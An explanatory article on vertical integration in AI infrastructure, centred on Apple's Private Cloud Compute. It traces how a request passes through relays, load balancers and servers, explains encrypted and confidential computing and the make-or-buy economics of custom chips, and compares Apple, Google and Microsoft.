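# Owning the chip, the operating system and the data centre: vertical integration in AI infrastructure and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

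## The layers of an AI service and who can see the data in them

An AI service runs a trained model on computers in a data centre to answer requests from phones, laptops and other devices, and from other programs. Engineers call this inference, to distinguish it from the training that produced the model. Several layers of equipment and software lie between the user and the model, and in many services they belong to different companies. The company that offers the app may not own the servers or the chips inside them.

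Vertical integration is the opposite arrangement, in which one company owns several successive layers of a product, here the chip, the operating system, the servers and the service. Apple, Google and Microsoft all own much of this stack. At the lowest layer, the main choice is between custom and merchant chips. A company designs a custom chip for its own use, although an outside factory usually makes it. Apple's AI servers, for example, use Apple's own processors. Any buyer can purchase a merchant chip, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU. Blackwell is also an accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI models.

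Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is vertically integrated largely to protect privacy. Apple introduced it in 2024 to handle the parts of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, that are too demanding to run on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers built on Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system, and promises that nobody except the user can access the data, "not even Apple staff". In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to NVIDIA hardware in Google's cloud, as *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes.

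Anyone building or buying an AI service has to work out what to own, how much owning it will cost, and how an outsider could check the privacy claims. These questions are hard to separate. A company that rents its servers avoids the expense of designing them, but its promise to users then depends partly on someone else's hardware and staff. Tracing a single request through the service helps show how much.

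### One request, from phone to data centre and back

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reverse-engineers Apple's client software to find out where AI requests are processed. On macOS 15.4, the Summarize command in Mail sends the email's text to PCC, while a smaller model on the device generates the short preview that appears automatically. (Elsewhere the paper suggests that switching on Apple Intelligence sends every email to PCC, which contradicts its own test results.) The operating system chooses between the local and remote models without telling the user, and no setting keeps all processing on the device.

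If a task is sent to PCC, the device builds a request from the prompt, the name of the desired model and some settings. It then encrypts the request with the public keys of particular servers, called PCC nodes. Data encrypted with a node's public key can be decrypted only with the matching private key, which is held inside the node.

The encrypted request goes first to a **network relay** run by a company other than Apple. Internet traffic normally carries the sender's IP address, which can identify a household or an office. The relay operator sees this address but cannot read the request. It forwards the request under the relay's own address, so Apple's servers receive the contents without the user's address. Dittmar and colleagues point out that this separation holds only as long as the two companies do not exchange addresses. An ordinary AI service has no such relay and receives the user's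 address directly.

The next layers are a gateway and a **load balancer**. The gateway checks a single-use credential that proves the sender is allowed to use the service but doesn't identify them. This credential travels outside the encrypted part of the request. The load balancer spreads requests over the available servers. In PCC it handles only a little routing information, such as which model the request needs.

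Software running on the node's **server operating system** decrypts the request, and from this point the email is readable text on a computer that the user does not own. The operating system controls which programs may run and moves data between the network, the memory and the **accelerator**.

The **model** is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the accelerator does the arithmetic that applies them to the email. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) divides the processing that follows into two stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In the decoding stage, it produces the answer one token at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the server keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a store called the key-value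 cache. The summary then returns to the phone through the same layers.

### Why the server needs readable text

Messaging services such as iMessage use end-to-end encryption. The sender's device encrypts a message, the recipient's device decrypts it, and the servers in between cannot read it. This works because those servers only have to deliver the message. In an AI service, the server has to process the message, so it is one of the two ends. PCC encrypts the request all the way from the phone to the node, but that encryption no longer protects the request once the node starts processing it.

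The arithmetic shows why. The central operation in a language model is attention, which Yu and colleagues write as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes by multiplying the text by its weights, and d is the size of the model's internal vectors. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each token is to each other token. Softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, which determine how much of each token's content in V goes into the result. An ordinary cipher's output looks random, so multiplying it by the weights would give meaningless numbers, and decrypting them would not recover a summary.

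Fully homomorphic encryption is an exception. It is a family of ciphers whose output keeps enough mathematical structure for a server to add and multiply values without the key. Kun (2026), a developer of Google's software for this purpose, writes in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that unless someone breaks the cryptography, the computer never gets "even a single bit of information" about the data. This guarantee covers the input, the output and all intermediate values.

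Computing on encrypted data is slow. Functions such as softmax are not sums and products, so programmers must replace them with approximations that are. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted data's limited capacity, and when that runs out the server must perform a slow refresh, called bootstrapping, before continuing. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, put the overhead at up to 10,000 times the normal computation.

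Researchers have cut the times considerably in the past year. In February 2026, Yu and colleagues needed just under 100 seconds per output token for Llama-3-8B, a small open model with eight billion weights. At that rate, a 100-token summary would take more than two and a half hours. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addressed the prefill stage of the same model. With a prompt of 128 private tokens, perhaps a hundred English words, prefill took 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

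On 30 November 2026 the encryption company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs the similar Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted data. According to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), it uses eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and begins to answer within five seconds. It generates 1.7 tokens per second, according to Belfort's *Current limitations*, so the same 100-token summary would take about a minute. That is tolerable for some purposes, but the eight GPUs serve one user at a time and the prompt cannot exceed 128 tokens, which rules out most long emails. Each user with a private key would also have to upload about 45 gigabytes of supporting keys once, so a provider with a million such users would have to store about 45 petabytes of keys.

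Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) judged existing systems "far from practical deployment" in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, a tutorial for database researchers. Bel-0 weakens that verdict for short overnight jobs on a small model, but a company that wants to serve a large model to many people at conversational speed still has to decrypt their requests on the server. Even a fast version would leave some gaps. Belfort notes that the server would still have the time, size and network address of each request, and that the user would have no proof that the server had run the right model.

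Encryption also cannot ensure that the server deletes the data. Dittmar and colleagues observe that once a node has decrypted an email, only the node's software can ensure that the text is deleted. The readable data at that stage also includes the summary, the key-value cache and any temporary copies that the programs have made.

### Who can ordinarily read the request

In a conventional data centre, a fair number of people and systems can reach that text. Apple had a rival design to promote when it listed the usual routes in 2024, but later incidents at other companies suggest that the list was reasonable.

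The most obvious people who can see a service's data are its administrators, the engineers who keep it running. They can usually open a remote shell, which lets them type commands on a server from elsewhere. For serious outages, companies often also provide "break-glass" access, which carries very wide powers. A company can be careful about who receives such access and still have little control over how they use it. For example, an engineer who backs up a failing server may accidentally copy users' data.

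Logging systems can capture user data without anyone reading it at the time. Servers routinely record what they are doing so that engineers can trace faults later, and a new software release may start recording prompts by accident. Load balancers are a particular weak point because many of them terminate TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, meaning that they decrypt each request before passing it on. A single troubleshooting session on such a machine could record thousands of requests in full.

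Logs can also remain after the requests are finished. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the research outlet Cybernews found an exposed storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious party copied them. Some services also keep data deliberately. Dittmar and colleagues describe Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as storing chat histories and using them to improve the models.

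If a service rents its computers, the cloud operator can also gain access to the data, because it controls the physical machines and the software that divides them among customers. Chrapek and colleagues count cloud providers, cluster administrators and other tenants of the same hardware among the possible attackers. The user may not know that these companies are involved. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses, disclosed its second security incident. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that the exposed material included chats from the AI assistant of Notion, a maker of note-taking software.

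Between July and November, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web addresses and decoy passwords that would raise an alarm if used. Outsiders visited the addresses and tried the passwords (summarised in BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). An alarm proves that somebody obtained the prompt, but does not by itself show at which layer. Dragos reports evidence that some providers were compromised and that marketplace companies, which resell access to models, read customers' prompts without permission.

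Intruders can also reach the data. Ransomware groups target administrators' credentials because they give access to everything an administrator can reach. According to Apple, the usual design of cloud services increases the risk, because every application server holds a password for the whole user database, so an attacker who compromises one server can reach any user's records. An attacker without credentials may instead send a request designed to exploit a flaw in the server's software. Apple offers rewards to researchers who find such flaws first, as described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

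Stolen user accounts are a separate problem. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*, reported that infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords, had collected AI-service logins from 80,000 organisations. Changing the password may not end a session the thief has already opened. More secure servers would not stop a thief who logs in as the user, but the thief would find less if the service kept no chat history.

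The table compares what each layer handles in a conventional service with what it handles in PCC as Apple designed it.

| Layer | Conventional AI service | PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Network relay | Usually absent; the service receives the user's IP address | IP address, but no readable content |
| Load balancer | Often the full readable request | Routing information and a single-use credential |
| Server operating system | Readable request, within reach of remote shells and general logs | Readable request, with no remote shell or general-purpose log |
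| Accelerator and model | Readable request in numerical form | Readable request in numerical form |

### Terms for the protections

Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, asks whether a private AI service relies on a promise about how it handles data or on technical limits to what it can do. Most companies offer a promise. Explaining the technical limits requires specialised terms that build on one another.

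A **root of trust** is the hardware component on which all later security checks depend. If it is faulty or an attacker has altered it, passing those checks doesn't show that the system is secure. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), the root of trust in the Google servers that now run part of PCC is Titan, Google's own security chip.

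**Secure boot** is a start-up process in which the machine checks each piece of software before running it. Apple brought the technique from the iPhone to the PCC node. A node runs only programs that Apple has signed, so an administrator cannot run an unsigned one, even during an outage.

Secure boot protects a machine but doesn't let a distant user check what software it is running. **Remote attestation** makes this possible through a statement, signed by the machine's hardware, that identifies exactly what software is running. Before an iPhone sends an email to PCC, it compares the node's statement with a public list of approved releases. If the node's software is not on the list, the phone will not encrypt the request for that node.

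The **trusted computing base** is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security promise to hold. A smaller base leaves fewer places for a mistake that would break the promise. Chrapek and colleagues compare the size of this base in two Intel technologies, TDX and SGX. TDX protects an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with a complete operating system inside it, and the user has to trust all of that system. SGX protects a single application with a thin supporting layer, so the user has to trust much less, but complex AI software is harder to run on it.

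Both are forms of **confidential computing**, which processes data inside a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. NVIDIA sells the same kind of protection on its GPUs and says that PCC uses its Blackwell chips in Google's cloud. The slowdown is small next to that of homomorphic encryption. Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on H100 GPUs and under 10 per cent on Intel processors, although with TDX the loss rose to 12 to 24 per cent when the model ran across two processors.

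Isolation gives a weaker guarantee because the email is still readable inside the isolated area, and its secrecy depends on the chip maker having built the isolation correctly. In Google's data centres, Apple counts every component, from the firmware to the application code, as part of the trusted computing base, rather than relying on the isolation alone.

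## Choosing which layers to own

Apple, Google and Microsoft all combine their own parts with parts from other companies. The table shows what each company designs, buys or rents as of late 2026. Apple's column covers PCC only.

| Layer | Apple (PCC) | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Designs Apple silicon; rents NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs from Google | Designs TPUs (Ironwood on sale, eighth generation announced); buys NVIDIA GPUs | Designs Maia 200, with Maia 300 due in 2027; buys NVIDIA and AMD chips |
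| CPU | Designs Apple silicon; rents Intel CPUs from Google | Designs Axion; buys Intel and AMD CPUs | Designs Cobalt 200; buys Intel and AMD CPUs |
| Security chip | Designs the Secure Enclave; relies on Titan in Google Cloud | Designs Titan; also relies on security processors in bought CPUs | Designs the Azure Integrated HSM; also relies on security processors in bought CPUs |
| Host operating system | Writes a cut-down iOS; approves all PCC software in Google Cloud | Maintains its own version of Linux | Maintains its own version of Windows |
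| Network | Hires outside relay operators; uses Google's network in Google Cloud | Designs the Virgo network and the links between TPUs | Adds its own network card and protocol to standard Ethernet |
| Building | Owns some, rents space in others, uses Google's | Owns some, leases others | Owns some, leases others |
| Model | Develops Apple Foundation Models with Google | Develops Gemini | Develops MAI models; licenses OpenAI's |

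### Where each company depends on others

For Apple's own servers, the top three rows describe a single component. Apple silicon puts the CPU, the graphics processor that runs the model and the Secure Enclave, Apple's security processor, on one chip. Apple has not named the chip's generation in its announcements. In Google Cloud, these parts are separate and come from NVIDIA, Intel and Google.

Apple's models depend on Google too. Apple built its current family of five with Google and trained them on cloud TPUs, Google's accelerators. Two of the models run on the user's device and two on PCC's Apple silicon. The fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve operating other software, and runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud.

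Google comes closest to owning everything. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) describes the company's counterpart to PCC as running on "one seamless Google stack". But other companies do part of the chip design. According to the analyst firm NAND Research, Broadcom is designing the TPU 8t, Google's eighth-generation training chip, and MediaTek is designing the TPU 8i, the inference chip of the same generation. A design partner typically turns the customer's plan into a circuit layout that a factory can make. In *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, Liu (2026) reports that Google is adding more partners.

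It is unclear when customers will get the new chips. In April 2026, Vahdat promised them for later that year in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. In November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all the eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", and NAND Research expects general availability in late 2027. For now, customers can rent Ironwood, the seventh generation, or the older Trillium.

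Microsoft started later. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) calls Maia 200 the company's first chip and system optimised specifically for inference. In August, ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) described Microsoft as preparing to install it. Microsoft announced the successor, Maia 300, in October (Borkar and Dighe, 2026, *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*). According to *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026), the company plans to install it at gigawatt scale from 2027.

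A company can also own part of a layer. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a network of up to 6,144 accelerators that runs on standard Ethernet, a technology with many suppliers. Microsoft designed only the network card and the protocol for moving data between chips.

None of the three owns a factory that could make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Apple's processors, Google's TPUs and Microsoft's Maia 200. It also makes NVIDIA's GPUs, so a company that replaces them with a custom chip still depends on TSMC. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes from a handful of specialist manufacturers.

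### Renting a building and renting a server

Apple's audit reports suggest that it already used third-party data centres for PCC before it announced PCC on Google Cloud, a move it described as extending its privacy commitments "to third-party data centers for the first time". A report by the accounting firm EY on how Apple prepares PCC servers for use, covering May 2025 to April 2026, names three data-centre companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, as suppliers of physical security. In a description attached to the report, Apple lists co-location sites alongside its own data centres. An earlier EY report names the same companies for a period starting on 31 July 2024, almost two years before the Google announcement. Neither report gives the share of PCC nodes in rented space.

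Under **co-location**, a company puts its own servers in another company's building. The landlord provides floor space, electricity, cooling, guards and locked doors. The tenant chooses the machine, checks it on arrival and decides what runs on it. In a public cloud, the operator owns the machine and takes over most of that work, including repairs. Apple presumably meant that PCC had never before run on another operator's servers, and the audits don't contradict that narrower claim.

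A cloud operator's employees have more ways to compromise a server than a landlord's do. A dishonest employee of the landlord might steal a server or attach equipment to it, but has no account on the machine. A cloud operator's employee could also install altered parts before the server enters service, or change the low-level software that runs beneath the customer's. Apple therefore keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation to rely on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors.

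The news site AppleInsider blurred this distinction before the June announcement, when it said Apple's servers would remain under Apple's control inside a Google building. That would be true of co-location, but PCC on Google Cloud uses Google's machines. Apple's control comes mainly from its devices, which trust only software that Apple has approved.

Co-location requires some trust as well. Apple expects its landlords to review every quarter who has access, to withdraw a departing employee's access within 24 hours and to keep camera footage for 90 days. EY did not test whether they do this. Apple relies on the landlords' own audit reports, which it reviews once a year.

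### The economics of making or buying

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that companies exist, even though markets are good at coordinating production, because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find suppliers, discover their prices and negotiate contracts, and neither side can foresee everything the buyer will need over a long contract. A company avoids some of these costs by directing its own employees. But management becomes harder as the company takes on more activities, so it should stop expanding when one more transaction would cost as much to organise inside as outside.

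Apple has struggled to pool its teams' servers since at least 2013, according to AppleInsider's summary of a report in The Information. By 2023, two people in succession had taken on the job, and both left after their projects failed. A team with spare machines could not lend them to another team. A company that owns its servers doesn't have to negotiate with a cloud provider for them, but it still has to allocate them among its teams.

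In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) offered a test for which transactions a company should bring inside, something Coase's argument doesn't provide. The test is based on asset specificity, meaning how much value an investment loses if the buyer and seller stop doing business with each other. The buyer may have several bidders before signing a contract, but once both sides have invested in working together, each can threaten to leave unless the other accepts worse terms, which economists call **hold-up**.

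Suppose a company spends $100 million adapting its software to one supplier's accelerator, and the work would be worth only $20 million on any other chip. The supplier can raise its prices by up to $80 million in total before the company would do better to switch. A company that foresees this may refuse to invest, insist on a long contract or make the chip itself.

Williamson expressed the choice as a sum. Let k stand for asset specificity. ΔC(k) is the extra cost of producing the part in-house, and ΔG(k) is the extra cost of managing that production compared with managing a contract. The company should make the part if

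ΔC(k) + ΔG(k) < 0

For a standard part, k is close to zero and both terms are positive. An outside supplier can pool many customers' orders, and competition deters it from exploiting the buyer, who spends little on managing the contract. As the part becomes more specialised, the supplier has fewer other customers for it, so its cost advantage shrinks. The risk of hold-up also makes the contract more expensive to manage, until ΔG turns negative and eventually outweighs ΔC. A large buyer reaches that point at a lower level of specialisation, because it can achieve more of the supplier's economies of scale on its own.

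In this model ΔC never drops below zero, so no company would make a part just to save on production. That assumption fits accelerators poorly because ΔC compares the buyer's and supplier's production costs, but a buyer pays the supplier's price, and a supplier with few rivals can charge well above cost. Avoiding that margin can justify a custom chip even where hold-up is unlikely.

Economists also disagree about how common hold-up is. Fisher Body built car bodies for General Motors at cost plus 17.6 per cent. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) argued that Fisher exploited this contract when demand soared, and that General Motors bought the whole company in 1926 to escape. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) examined the records and found no hold-up. General Motors had already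 owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919. Coase thought that the prospect of future orders usually restrains a supplier, and pointed to A. O. Smith, which made car frames for General Motors for decades without being taken over.

Google's relationship with Broadcom looks more like the A. O. Smith case. The two have worked together through several generations of TPU. Instead of buying Broadcom to guard against dependence, Google has brought in MediaTek as a second supplier, which often costs less than ownership.

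### Integrated and modular products

Separate companies can design the parts of a modular product because the parts connect through stable, published interfaces. In an integrated product, changing one part means changing others. Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden (2001), in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, argue that integrated companies have the advantage while a product still performs worse than customers want, because their engineers can adjust every part at once. Once the product performs better than customers need, they start to care about price, convenience and customisation, and the advantage shifts to companies that make modules.

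Baldwin and Clark's *Design Rules* (2000) explains the appeal of modules in terms of options. A buyer can try a new part and keep the old one if the new one is worse, so a failed trial loses only the money spent on it. If the new part's quality follows a normal distribution centred on the old part's, one trial improves quality by an expected 0.40 standard deviations or so, and trying two and keeping the best part improves it by about 0.68. The buyer of an integrated product has to replace everything together, and so cannot keep the best version of each part.

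In a well-known failure of his theory, Christensen predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not succeed. Thompson (2013), in *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, replied that consumers value qualities that are hard to measure, such as ease of use, and never have enough of them. Privacy may be similar, since users cannot easily tell how much they are getting.

PCC on Google Cloud also fits the theory poorly. Extra performance should matter most for Apple's most demanding work, but AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which does that work, is the only model Apple runs on bought-in hardware. That hardware combines chips from three companies. Apple runs its less demanding models on its own servers, which put everything on one chip.

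### Reasons to own a layer

Google makes the fullest case for **designing parts together**. According to Vahdat, its engineers sized the TPU 8i's on-chip memory to fit the key-value caches of reasoning models in everyday use, and the Virgo network to carry the traffic from training trillion-parameter models. Google also designs its data centres and cooling around the chips, which helps now that electricity is a constraint as well as chip supply. A merchant chip has to suit many customers' models and data centres. But Vahdat compares the new TPUs mainly with Google's older ones, so we can't tell from his figures how much of the improvement comes from joint design and how much from ordinary progress between generations.

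Owning a layer can also **avoid a supplier's margin**. Spengler (1950) showed in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* that when two companies in a supply chain both have market power, each adds a margin, and the final price is higher than a merged company would charge. A custom accelerator removes the GPU seller's margin, although the factory, the memory makers and any design partner still charge theirs. Whether the saving exceeds the cost of designing the chip depends on volume.

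Designing its own accelerator only partly gives a company **assured supply**. It no longer has to wait for NVIDIA to allocate it GPUs, but it competes with NVIDIA for TSMC's production. Its position improves mostly because it can run the same work on its own chips or NVIDIA's, which should help it negotiate with either supplier.

**Control over updates and security** is the reason closest to Apple's purpose. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that no contract covers every event, and it defines ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Contracts often don't cover a newly discovered security flaw. Apple writes the operating system for its PCC nodes and bases it on iOS, so the nodes also inherit protections that Apple develops for the iPhone.

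In Google Cloud, attestation gives Apple some of the control it would have if it owned the infrastructure. If Google changed the software on a node without Apple's approval, Apple's devices would stop sending requests to that node. But if Intel were slow to repair a flaw in its processor, Apple could only keep using the processor or stop. In either case, stopping would protect the data but interrupt the service.

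### Reasons to buy

Designing a chip costs roughly the same whether a company needs ten thousand or a million, so a supplier that sells to everyone has the advantage of spreading that cost over more chips. Google has begun to act as such a supplier. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, reports nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities, and some can now install the chips in their own data centres. Apple instead spreads the cost across its own devices. It would develop Apple silicon for its phones and computers anyway, so PCC adds only the cost of turning those chips into servers.

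Buying also preserves a choice among suppliers. Google Cloud offers customers NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems and Intel and AMD processors alongside its own TPUs and Axion processors. This choice is worth less if switching means rewriting software, so a buyer should estimate the cost of switching before signing a contract.

The last advantage is **faster hardware turnover**. Vahdat points out that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google had to anticipate the demand for inference several years before it could sell a chip for it. A company that guesses wrong has to keep using its own design or write it off. A buyer can wait to see which products work, although large buyers often have to commit to orders well in advance.

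Companies sometimes buy a part even when they make their own. Google's TPU 8t and 8i both use its Axion chip as their host processor, and Vahdat credited this with energy savings that separately designed parts could not match. Yet Google chose AMD's Epyc, from a family launched in October 2024, for the TPU 8tx, a version for customers who need confidential computing. Google has not explained why. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that Google's confidential virtual machines run only on AMD and Intel processors, and that Google's security staff have already examined AMD's security firmware in depth. Axion would have needed the same scrutiny before launch. If that was the reason, Google judged that these customers would benefit more from years of outside testing than from a Google-made processor.

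### How the reasoning fits the three companies

Apple doesn't rent PCC nodes to anyone, so it has to recover the cost of the servers indirectly, by making iPhones and Macs more attractive. Volume is therefore the weakest part of its case for ownership. AppleInsider, citing The Information, reports that unnamed former employees put average use of PCC capacity at only 10 per cent, with more servers waiting in warehouses.

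If that figure is right, Apple did not go to Google simply because it had run out of servers. AppleInsider argues that renting lets Apple add capacity as soon as demand requires it, and Apple expected the new Siri to increase use sharply. Servers with low average use can also be full at busy times. But the kind of server probably mattered more than the number, because Apple optimised AFM 3 Cloud Pro for NVIDIA GPUs and idle Apple silicon could not simply have taken over its work.

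The arrangement exposes Apple to hold-up by a company that also competes with it in phones. Google supplies model technology, training chips and now servers. Apple could in principle move AFM 3 Cloud Pro to another cloud with NVIDIA GPUs, but the security work would be harder to move because the two companies built it around Google's Titan chip and machines. In Williamson's terms, that joint engineering is the specific asset. Apple's size gives it some protection, because Google would not want to lose a company that was already its largest corporate cloud customer in 2021.

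Google sells advertising and cloud computing, and its own services created enough demand for it to start designing its own chips. It designed the first TPUs for internal needs such as voice recognition and translation. Outside sales spread the development cost further, but they also push Google towards modularity, because customers want to keep their existing tools. Google Cloud therefore supports PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models, on TPUs. As TPUs move into other companies' buildings, Google also has to persuade those customers to trust hardware they did not design, much as Google and NVIDIA have to persuade Apple.

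Microsoft's cloud and software businesses have different chip needs. Many cloud customers arrive with programs written for NVIDIA GPUs, so Microsoft has to offer those GPUs even if it designs its own chips. Signal65's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* describes a fleet that continues to include both NVIDIA and AMD accelerators. In its own products, Microsoft controls the software and can adapt it to its Maia chip. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Maia will become the primary inference system for those products. Microsoft has thus put its custom chip where switching hardware is easiest and demand is most predictable.

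These cases fit the theory, but they are a weak test of it. The theory includes so many reasons on each side that most outcomes could fit it, and all three companies are far larger than most that face the same decision.

### A decision procedure

A company can take the layers one at a time and ask three questions about each.

1. **Who could hold you up?** Count the suppliers that could replace the present one, and estimate the time and money a switch would take, including new software and repeated security tests. If switching is cheap, buy. If it is expensive, consider a second supplier, a standard interface or a longer contract before ownership. Check the supplier's suppliers too, since a custom chip and a merchant GPU may come from the same factory.

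2. **Does your volume cover the fixed cost?** Multiply the saving per server by the number of servers you expect to keep busy, and compare the result with the cost of designing and maintaining the layer. Idle servers save nothing. If the total falls short, ownership needs a justification other than money.

3. **Does the security promise depend on control of the layer?** Work out what a dishonest supplier could do there, and whether the user's device would detect it before sending any data. If it would, renting may be safe enough. Otherwise the company has to own the layer, add an independent check or promise less.

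The answers conflict most often where security depends on a layer that the company cannot afford to build. One solution is Apple's requirement for two independent roots of trust in Google Cloud, which means an attacker would have to compromise both vendors. A small customer may not be able to negotiate such terms, in which case it should tell its users which suppliers they are trusting.

A company that needs 200 servers to offer law firms a private AI assistant could not recover the cost of designing an accelerator, so it should buy or rent GPUs with confidential computing and keep its software portable between vendors. The operating system is a better candidate for ownership. The privacy promise depends on removing remote shells and general-purpose logs, and a small team can do this because Linux is free to modify. The company can rent data-centre space from many landlords, but should install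 its own servers if it doesn't want to trust a cloud operator's hardware. It can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so that no supplier can withdraw the model or change it without warning.

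## Working out whether a custom chip pays

A custom chip saves money partly by avoiding the supplier's margin. The rest of the saving has to come from engineering, and a company has more ways to save if it also controls the network, the model and the compiler (the program that turns a model into instructions for the chip).

### Where the efficiency comes from

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, so AI chips give much of their area to **matrix units**. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the one in Google's Ironwood chip as a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The chip loads the model's weights into the grid and holds them there. The numbers that represent the text stream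 in from the edge, and partial sums pass from cell to cell until the finished results come out, so the chip never has to write an intermediate sum to memory.

This works well only when the grid is full. If a table is narrower than 256, the compiler pads it with zeros, and the cells that multiply those zeros do no useful work. Llama 3 8B's attention calculation uses a width of 128, so at most half the grid does useful work at that stage. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses 64, so at most a quarter does. GPUs lose much less because their matrix units are smaller. A company that trains its own models can choose widths that suit its chip, as Google can with Gemini, but a customer who brings a model designed for GPUs may get worse performance from the same chip.

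**Low-precision arithmetic** saves space and time. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the chip can move four times as many 4-bit weights per second. Its multipliers can also be smaller. Microsoft says Maia 200 peaks at over 10 quadrillion operations per second in a 4-bit format and over 5 quadrillion in an 8-bit one. The drawback is rounding, and Ibarra and colleagues report some loss of quality when NVIDIA GPUs run models in 4 bits instead of 8. Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic, which matters when comparing it with NVIDIA's chips. Google added native 4-bit support in the TPU 8i.

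During decoding, the limit is usually **memory bandwidth**, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. To produce each token, the chip has to read all the weights used for that token. Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of main memory and reads 7 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes about 31 milliseconds. If a model filled that memory and used every weight for every token, no user could receive more than about 32 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic. One read can serve many users at once, so servers group requests into batches. Speculative decoding also helps. A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

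Google ran into this limit with its first TPU, which it installed in 2015. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, found that memory held back four of the six applications they tested, and estimated that the faster memory of a contemporary GPU would have tripled the chip's speed. Designers now put more memory on the chip itself, where reading is quickest. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood. Microsoft's Maia 300 has about 20 per cent less main-memory bandwidth than NVIDIA's Rubin, and Microsoft compensates by keeping data on the chip or in the nearest memory stack, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*.

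A designer who knows what a chip will run can also leave out features it doesn't need. CPUs contain caches, branch predictors and circuits that reorder instructions, which help with unpredictable programs. Inference repeats the same known steps, so Google left these features out of the first TPU. This also made response times more predictable, which matters for a service that has to answer nearly every request within a fixed time. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) goes further and proposes building one model's weights into the chip's metal wiring, so changing the model would mean remaking part of the chip.

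Leaving too many operations out of a custom chip is expensive. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, points out that if a model needs an operation the accelerator lacks, a CPU or GPU has to perform it, so the company pays for both processors.

Large models run on many chips, which have to exchange results at every layer. In groups of about a thousand TPU 8i chips, Google's new network layout cuts the longest route between two chips from about 16 steps to about 7. Google also writes the software that uses these networks, so it can make transfers overlap with calculation. On its Ironwood chip, one such change raised throughput by 4 to 14 per cent. Another made the chip process data in smaller blocks, which left room to fetch the next block in advance. With that change, a very small test model decoded 49 per cent faster. Both improvements came from software on finished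 chips, so engineering costs continue after the chips are delivered.

Some of this work can happen before the chip exists. Microsoft simulated the calculations and network traffic of language models while designing Maia 200, and says models ran on the chip within days of the first packaged parts arriving. By January 2026 it had installed the chip in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa.

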